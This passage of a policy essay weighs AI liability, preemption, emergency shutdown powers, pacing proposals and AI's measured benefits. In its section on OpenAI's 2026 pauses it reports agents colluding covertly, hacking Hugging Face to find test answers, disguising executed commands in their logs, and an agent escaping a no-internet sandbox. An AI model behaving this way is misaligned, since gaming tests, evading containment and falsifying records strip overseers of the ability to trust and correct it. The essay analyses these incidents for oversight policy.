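Liability lets a court order a company to compensate people it has harmed. It requires no licences or agency, and officials do not have to know in advance which precautions work, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out. But victims who sue for negligence have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company.

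Under strict liability, a victim must prove that the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, moves partway toward this standard. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. In the United States, senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people bring federal claims over defective AI systems.

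Liability works badly for the largest disasters because companies can go bankrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save society $500 million a year on average. But a company with $2 billion in assets can lose only $2 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of only $10 million a year, less than it costs. Only a company with more than $4 billion to lose would save money by taking the precaution.

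Compulsory insurance could fill some of the gap, as it does for nuclear plants, and insurers would inspect what they insure. But they would struggle to price an accident that has never happened. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages after accidents that could have been much worse. If one in a thousand minor break-ins by AI agents would turn into a $100 billion disaster, each break-in represents an expected loss of $100 million, and the company would pay that while it could still afford to. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would be a guess. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than about nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a $100 million award for $1 million of damage might not survive an appeal.

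Liability therefore suits harms that are common and limited, such as bad medical advice or a hacked database. It cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. It works well alongside disclosure, because a court can compare what a company did with its published safety framework. The main choice for legislators is whether obeying the safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) calls for legal safe harbours so that companies feel free to experiment. Anthropic opposes automatic protection. Its position makes more sense while safety tests are immature, because a company could pass all of them and still have ignored an obvious danger.

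### One national rule or many state ones

Frazier argues that while Congress waits, California legislates for 300 million Americans, most of whom cannot vote there. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in practice set the rule for everyone. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also wants uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. In December 2025, Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

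State laws are a patchwork for everyday uses of AI, but much less so for frontier safety. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will usually satisfy both. States also moved first, and Congress can copy what worked. Other legislatures can avoid mistakes such as the gap in California's definition of an incident. If Congress had barred states from acting in 2024, there would be no American disclosure law to learn from.

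The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that this idea had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The FRONTIER Act instead blocks state duties on the subjects it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this provision targets.

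Companies would gain and lose duties as a result. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same developer would fall below the $1 billion spending threshold and would only have to report on new models and critical incidents. OpenAI, however, would face an outside assessor for the first time and have a broader duty to report accidents. The trade looks reasonable if the new federal office works, but poor if a president leaves it unstaffed.

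Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal. Another model is the Clean Air Act, which lets California set stricter car emissions rules if the federal government grants a waiver, and lets other states copy them. The fairest compromise may be a trigger clause, under which federal law would preempt state laws only once the federal office had issued its rules and licensed enough assessors to do the work. State laws would come back into force if the office stopped functioning. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed on preemption, so they could still add such a clause to the bill.

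Preemption can also affect lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims by injured patients. The following year it allowed similar claims against the makers of approved drugs, because Congress had written the drug law differently. If an AI law doesn't address whether it blocks such claims, victims would have to litigate for years to find out whether they can sue.

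### Whether companies are writing rules for themselves

Anthropic helped to pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's federal proposal. Regulatory capture is a known risk when companies support rules for their own industry. When Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the law. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. The law may have both protected Philip Morris and reduced smoking.

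Trump made nearly the opposite charge, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. The same rule cannot both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition, so critics need to look at particular provisions.

Parts of Anthropic's proposal would benefit the company. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hires evaluators, so those duties would cost it little and might burden a rival that does neither. Another provision would set up channels for reporting attempts to train a cheaper model on a leading model's answers. This could keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, but it would also protect the leading companies' products from cheaper competitors. Legislators should ask for the security and commercial arguments separately.

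Other parts would hurt the company. Fines would grow with its worldwide revenue, an agency could stop its next release, and complying with the rules would not protect it from lawsuits. Start-ups below the thresholds would have no duties at all. The burden would fall hardest on a challenger just above the thresholds, which would have to find an evaluator from the same short list as everyone else. A public fund for evaluators would help, as would a rule requiring evaluators to accept smaller developers on the same terms as larger ones.

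A company's actions are better evidence than its motives. Under Anthropic's framework, a reader of the public risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. METR's review suggests that the August report fell short of this standard on the speed of research, and the later redactions made METR's assessment hard to check. A committee can use the company's proposal as a useful first draft and make the disclosure rules stricter than the company's own practice.

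### Matching duties to harms

Each duty suits some harms better than others, and a legislature can combine them. The table lists the costs if officials enforce the rules competently.

| Duty | Harm it can help prevent | Main cost | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Careless mistakes by companies that want to behave well | Almost none | A company under pressure ignores it |
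| Disclosure and incident reports | Repeated accidents, and risks that outsiders can act on | Staff time, and some secrets | Companies set weak standards or do not have to report near misses |
| Annual audit | Broken safety promises | Auditors' fees | The company keeps its promises, but they are too weak |
| Licensed assessor | Poor precautions in released and internal models | Scarce experts | Developers choose lenient assessors |
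| Testing with power to block a release | Cyberattacks and biological weapons that tests can detect | Delays to useful models | The tests miss a danger, or the harm comes from internal use |
| Ban on a specific practice | Uncontrolled automation of AI research | Slower progress on safety and medicine as well | Approval becomes a formality, or the work moves abroad |
| Ban on superintelligence | Loss of control to a system nobody can test safely | All the benefits of such a system | Vague definitions, secret work or other countries going ahead |
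| Liability | Limited, traceable harms | Lawsuits, and less open publication of models | The damage exceeds what the company can pay |

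## Holding the power to slow or stop development

An official who learns that an AI system is dangerous can do little without the legal power to stop it. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models for safety reasons. The company decided when to stop and when to resume, because no regulator had a clear power to make those decisions.

### The July break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack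 was outside their assignment. A handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, but none did.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face caught it, told law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's staff saw signs of an escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. They realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

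The attack did little damage. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and they ran their destructive cloud commands only as simulations. But they also developed a way to show one command in their records while running another, and Axios reports that this altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

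OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August, its first for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). An unreleased model called Astra, which OpenAI says had no part in the attack, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy. The policy committed OpenAI to pause at that level. On the day it announced the pause, the company said it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

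The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training exercise without internet access got around the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to escape.

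These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some work for days or weeks and stay in business. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and it had a commercial reason to resume early because its rivals kept working.

### What a government could have ordered

A government with the power to order a shutdown could not have used it during the July attack, because even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Reporting deadlines would not have helped much either, since they usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident. The law would first have needed to require OpenAI to monitor its own tests closely enough to notice the attack.

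After 20 July, officials would have wanted to preserve the records, keep similar models from running until someone had found the cause, and check the repairs. Prosecutors could have demanded records, but no American statute clearly lets an official order a company to stop training or testing a model. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June apply to what foreigners receive, so they are poorly suited to stopping a test inside an American company. Nor can a president simply fill the gap, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills to prevent a wartime strike without authority from Congress. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* argues that Congress's failure to act on AI has left all the power with the White House.

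Two bills introduced on 23 July would change this. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Lieu said people might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse" if they cannot turn off AI agents that go rogue, according to The Straits Times.

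The September incident showed that a developer's automatic stop can fail. A law should therefore require unannounced drills and make companies report how long each shutdown took. A reliable switch stops a hosted model's agents, including any that have broken into other systems, but it does not work on models whose weights have been published.

WLRN reports that under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

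That wording sets a high bar. The July attack was over before anyone knew who was behind it, and the agent in September only sent a chatbot some questions, so neither was plainly an imminent catastrophe. Both were still serious warnings. In his September essay on slowing development, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If officials have to wait until a danger like that is imminent, an eleven-day gap between attack and discovery would be far too long. A lower bar would let them act in time but lead to more mistakes, so each order should last only a short time.

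### Designing an emergency power

Governments already have emergency powers over other industries, and these differ most in how soon someone outside the executive has to agree.

| Power | Who uses it | Check on its length |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an aviation certificate in an emergency | The FAA | A separate board reviews the emergency within days if the holder asks, and decides the appeal within 60 days |
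| Suspending trading in a company's shares | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Each order lasts at most ten business days |
| Making emergency regulations in Britain | Ministers | The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them |
| Declaring a national emergency in the United States | The president | The emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it |

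Emergencies that the executive can renew tend to last. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Short time limits can also fail if officials can issue the same order again. In the 1970s the SEC stopped trading in one company's shares for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the SEC could not keep renewing the suspension on the same facts.

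An emergency power over AI could combine the better features of these laws. An official could stop work on a named model for ten days if the model had got past a limit set by its developer, a shutdown mechanism had failed, or a licensed assessor had reported a catastrophic risk. Both OpenAI incidents would have qualified, although nobody was hurt. The official would have to publish the reasons and could not issue a second order on the same evidence.

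Ten days is long enough to establish basic facts but probably not to explain them. After the July attack, METR listed questions an independent investigation should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of the model colluded and whether a particular part of training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, even though its engineers knew their own systems.

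A court could extend the order for up to 90 days at a time. The judges would need security clearances, technical advisers and a standard of proof that suits a rare disaster. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would lose almost every case, including ones in which the risk was 20%. Judges are better placed to decide whether the developer's safeguards work than to estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The government could show that the safeguards had failed, and the company could then show that it had fixed them. Any halt beyond six months should require a vote of the legislature, because by then it would be a policy on AI rather than a response to an incident.

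The choice of official matters because the power is easy to abuse. A commerce secretary answers to the president, and an administration in dispute with a company, as Trump's was with Anthropic, could find a pretext to halt its work. The head of a testing institute would be a better choice, though American courts have increasingly allowed presidents to dismiss such officials. Quick court review is therefore the stronger protection. The government could also compensate a company if the court found no reasonable basis for an order, which would make officials more careful.

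The order should stop only the dangerous activity. In September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, and had no need to cut off customers using older ones. A broad shutdown could help an attacker. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safety rules blocked much of the work, so its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Forlini. If an order had suspended every strong American model that week, other victims would have had the same problem.

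### Proposals to pace development

Pacing would slow all the leading developers in advance so that safety research could keep up, whereas an emergency order deals with one company after something has gone wrong. The best-known plan is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those dangers, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

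His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the plan but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If Musk is right, companies would accumulate more powerful models for internal use, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was an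 internal one.

Companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to slow down together, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Congress has protected some agreements between companies before. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The first Trump administration used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

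In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines the laws he wants. They include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. Zvi also considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". OpenAI had already called for mandatory national safety rules in September, though its published plan would make those rules depend on what models can do.

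The AI Futures Project made more specific proposals in August 2026. Gan describes the project's four options and what an inspector would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Option | The project's example | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power serves customers | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each computing job is for |
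| Make AI researchers use older models | A nine-month lag | Which model the researchers use |
| Cap the risk | A 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The cap targets the danger most directly, but it is the hardest to check because assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The example is also less cautious than it sounds, because if three companies each stayed at the 1% monthly limit for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30%.

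Legislators also have to choose between uncertainty about when new models will arrive and uncertainty about how dangerous they will be. If the law fixes shares of computing power, the timing is roughly predictable but the danger is not. If it caps the risk, development takes as long as the safety research does. The speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose is a compromise that would adjust as evidence arrives.

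### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's test of whether a risk cap and a deadline are compatible covers the period that begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. He starts from the AI Futures Project's guesses of 18 months at full speed and a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. In his model the hazard rate at any moment is

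λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of the current ability for a month, k is the danger of each unit of improvement, and v is the speed of improvement. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the danger halves each time S rises by about 0.69. If the hazard rates over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance means H is 1.39.

Under the formula, a company that improves its models at half the speed takes the same risky steps, so the total danger from k does not change. It also spends twice as long with each model, which doubles the danger from h. A slowdown therefore makes people safer only if researchers add to S quickly enough in the meantime.

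At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard rate, h, would be 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. The final model's rate is 57 times that, so it would have to halve about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

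Gan derives the time needed for each halving from another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that strict outside checks would cut the 75% risk to 40%. He treats those checks as equivalent to a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of safety research at its usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of the later danger. At that pace a halving takes about eight months. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, it would have 20 times as much but would learn only 2.7 times as fast, and a halving would take 2.9 months. The minimum time is therefore

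T = 17.2 / a

where T is in months and a is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's starting estimate. When a is 1, the answer is about 17 months, well within the limit of 30 (18 months of development plus a year's delay). If safety research is half as productive, a is 0.5 and the minimum is about 34 months. Even a company that did nothing but safety research would miss the deadline by more than four months.

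All of these inputs are judgements, and the 75% is much higher than most estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. When he tries such figures, he lowers the ceiling in proportion, so his conclusions do not change. A legislature might reasonably leave the ceiling unchanged, in which case his formulas give much shorter times.

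| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Halvings needed | Minimum time | Minimum time if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8 | 17 months | 34 months |
| 25% | 3.6 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 10% | 2.1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5% | 1.1 | 3 months | 6 months |

Only the top right figure exceeds 30 months. A legislator who thinks the risk is 10% can be fairly confident that a cap and a deadline are compatible, even if safety research is less productive than expected. A legislator who accepts the 75% estimate cannot be, because if that research is half as productive, the lowest cap that fits within 30 months allows about an 8% chance of catastrophe each month, which hardly anyone would vote for.

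The times are also minimums, since a company that put all its computing power into safety research could not develop anything. Gan's plan is to do safety research first and then develop at the usual speed, which works because the company's computing power doubles every six months in his scenario. After a year's delay, the company needs only an eighth of its computing power for development work that would have taken half before, and most of the rest can go toward improving safety. The plan works only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he estimates.

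An early pause works best if what researchers learn from today's models still applies to later ones. In Gan's main case, a year's pause at the start, with development resources moved to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If improving models make safety research three times as productive, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, waiting about nine months before pausing is better, but the risk then falls only to 27%. Researchers learn much less from a pause that gives the extra computing power to customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, and after about month 15 such a pause adds more danger than it removes.

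Companies could also reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying new models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, would cut the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Customers would lose about 11.5% of the value of their AI services during the period. A law requiring this would be easier to pass than a pause, but it would leave about a one-in-two chance of catastrophe if the initial risk is 75%.

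### The race with China

Johnson and Trump most often object that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up because it would no longer have the leader's advances to follow. On these figures, the United States could delay for some time without losing its lead, but not indefinitely. If China needed only six months, the deadline in Gan's model would shrink from 30 months to 24, and safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as he assumes. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down.

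The size of the lead depends partly on policy. If Chinese spies copied a frontier model's weights, the lead would disappear immediately, so a legislature that wants to slow development should first pay for better security. Export controls on advanced chips also extend the lead, and Amodei would keep them while seeking cooperation. But they make an agreement harder to reach, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has little reason to promise not to use them. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Congress could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the United States could lose part of its lead if the deal collapsed.

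### Checking compliance

Some promises to slow or stop development would be easier to verify than others, which partly answers the objection that nobody could tell whether a company or country was keeping its word. Inspectors could check a pause on large training runs fairly well, because large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and a cloud company can usually see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from research that makes models more capable would be much harder, because the same experiment can do both. A company that had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety would be tempted to relabel ordinary research as safety research. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to making superintelligence safe, and the following year it disbanded the team responsible.

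Evaluators who work inside a company could check what a computing job does instead of relying on its label. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar inspections under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, though they were enemies. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived next to one in Utah, and both checked what left the gates. The treaty eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. AI is harder to inspect, because someone can send a model out of a building over a cable and researchers can improve training methods without any unusual use of chips. Inspectors might detect a large secret training run but miss a small one that uses better methods. Negotiators should therefore expect some cheating and limit the largest training runs,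 which are the easiest to detect.

### Agreement between states

In Gan's model, an agreement with China would be most valuable if safety research proved difficult. If the research were half as productive as he estimates, his plan of safety research followed by normal development would delay new models by about 22 months, ten months longer than the United States could wait on its own. The plan would work if China held back for those ten months. If his estimate is right, the United States could finish the research without an agreement.

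The United States and China have begun with an incident hotline. They can use it without revealing how their models work, and a warning within hours could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. As a modest next step, they could promise to tell each other about emergency pauses. This might also reduce the pressure to resume early, since each government would know when the other had stopped.

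Congress could also make an American limit conditional on what China does. A law might slow the largest training runs for a year and continue the limit only if independent experts found that China had adopted a comparable one. China would then have a reason to match the limit, and American companies would not face an indefinite restriction that their Chinese rivals ignored. But a conditional limit would be a poor safeguard in the worst case, because it would end if China did not match it, which is when the race would be most dangerous. It should not replace the power to halt a particular model that has escaped control.

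Countries without leading developers could also influence an agreement on the pace of AI development. In return for joining, they could ask for guaranteed access to advanced models and for a warning before any shutdown that would affect their hospitals or banks. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their countries such access after the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June, according to Transformer. Countries could also use trade to press others to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and every UN member eventually joined. However, producers of those chemicals could develop substitutes, whereas nobody has yet found a substitute for the most powerful AI.

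## Securing and sharing the benefits

When a government delays an AI system, it also delays whatever good the system would do. Researchers have carefully measured those benefits in only a few fields so far. Laws that have little to do with AI, such as those on drug trials, schools and unemployment pay, also affect how quickly the benefits arrive and who gets them.

### What researchers have measured so far

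Driverless cars provide the clearest evidence of AI's benefits. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers in the same places would have had 3.77, which would make its cars' rate 82% lower.

Waymo chose how to make this comparison. It raised the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%, which is still very large. The comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped.

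In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent check of Waymo's crash figures, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its staff reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the company's own figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%, ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

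IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other driverless company, because federal rules make companies report their crashes but not their mileage. Congress could fix this with a short law requiring every operator to report its driverless miles in each city.

AI tutors had mixed results in two randomized trials reported in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils shared a device in pairs, and teachers planned the lessons and led the discussion afterwards. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

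The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Stronger pupils benefited more, with estimated gains of about 0.45 standard deviations for those who started one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for those who started one below.

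*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Children who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, which gives hints instead of answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the website achieves without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme costs about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. Even the small gain is therefore good value, but the AI may have contributed little to it.

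AI help can also harm learning if it just supplies answers. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

A legislature that buys AI tutors for its schools should also pay for teacher training and lesson time. It could supply the tutors to randomly chosen schools first, to learn whether they work before buying them for the rest.

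The measured gains to the whole economy come mostly from building AI, and much less from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the data-centre boom's effect on American output by running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra investment. That investment had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but he assumes that companies import three-quarters of it, which adds nothing to American output. In his simulation, the investment raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the spending of people whose shares had risen in value brought the total to about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year.

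Those gains could disappear. The model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year if the building stopped and AI shares lost their gains. Furman leaves out any rise in productivity, the lasting benefit that optimists expect, because he thinks the signs of it are "debatable and not large". A review by Federal Reserve staff, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also found small effects and concluded that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion after adjusting for how intensively companies were using their existing capacity.

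### Why new medicines will still take years

Medical advances could matter more than any of these gains, because in Jones's models longer lives justify far more risk than faster growth does. AI has already shortened the search for new drugs. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to find a target in the body for a fatal lung-scarring disease and a molecule to act on it. It chose the molecule, now called rentosertib, in 2021.

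Four years later the company published results from a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in those taking a placebo. These results are promising, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated that in the decade to 2020 a drug took an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval. Early safety trials took 2.3 years, medium-sized trials 3.6, large trials 3.3 and the FDA's review 1.3. Suppose that finding a drug and testing it in animals takes five years, and that AI cuts this to one and a half. The total would fall from 15.5 years to 12, a reduction of less than a quarter. Even if AI found drugs instantly, human trials and review would still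 take more than ten years at that pace.

Some of the time a clinical trial takes is unavoidable, since nobody can show in six months that a drug prevents deaths over three years. But hospital contracts, repeated ethics reviews and the search for patients also delay trials, and lawmakers could shorten these delays without accepting weaker evidence.

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how quickly a treatment can be tested. It enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals across the country followed one short protocol, researchers took much of the follow-up data from existing health records, and several drugs shared one comparison group. Trials for most diseases would take longer than three months, because the diseases kill more slowly and patients are harder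 to find.

Sharing a comparison group among drug trials would help with almost any disease. Testing five drugs in separate trials, each with 300 patients on the drug and 300 on the usual treatment, takes 3,000 patients. If the five drugs share one comparison group, it takes 1,800. This will matter more if AI produces many more drugs to test, because patients willing to join trials will then be scarce.

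Congress will have a good opportunity to speed up drug trials in 2027, because the law that lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs expires that September. Lawmakers could use the renewal to fund permanent trial networks for common diseases, so that a company could add its drug to a trial already under way. They could require each trial to use a single ethics board for all its hospitals. Federally funded studies generally have to do this already, and the FDA proposed the same for company trials in 2022. Lawmakers could also let companies submit results as they arrive, so that a promising drug waits less between trials.

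The FDA would need more staff for this. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. Congress should therefore pay for more reviewers instead of just shortening the deadlines.

Letting companies skip trials because an AI predicts a drug will work would be a different matter. By the industry group's figures, about 92% of drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, even though their designers had good reasons to believe in most of them. AI-designed drugs may do better, but few have gone far enough in trials to show it.

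Congress could also help people use existing AI. Frazier wants an Office of AI Adoption, modelled on the agency that brought electricity to American farms from the 1930s, with a corps of trained people to help small businesses. The comparison is imperfect because farms had no power lines, while most businesses can already buy AI online. But the Tennessee trial suggests that access is not enough, so the corps is the more useful part of his proposal.

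### Labour's share of income

American employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58% of gross domestic income (the total income the economy generates) in 1970 to the low fifties by 2022. Each percentage point is now worth about $340 billion a year, or roughly $2,100 per employee.

Generative AI cannot explain that fall, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A further fall would not prove that AI was replacing workers, because gross income includes the wear on equipment as part of the owners' share. A boom in chips that last only a few years can therefore lower labour's share even if nobody loses a job.

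Evidence of job losses is also limited. The unemployment rate published in early June was 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026). Carollo and colleagues describe the labour market effects as small and mixed, with some impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change is still to come.

A shift from wages to profits would also affect the government's budget, since American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital. Suppose, with invented rates, that the government takes 25% of wages and 15% of income from capital, and that another five percentage points of national income move from workers to owners. The government would lose about $170 billion a year, perhaps just as more people needed help.

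### Proposals to prepare workers and share the gains

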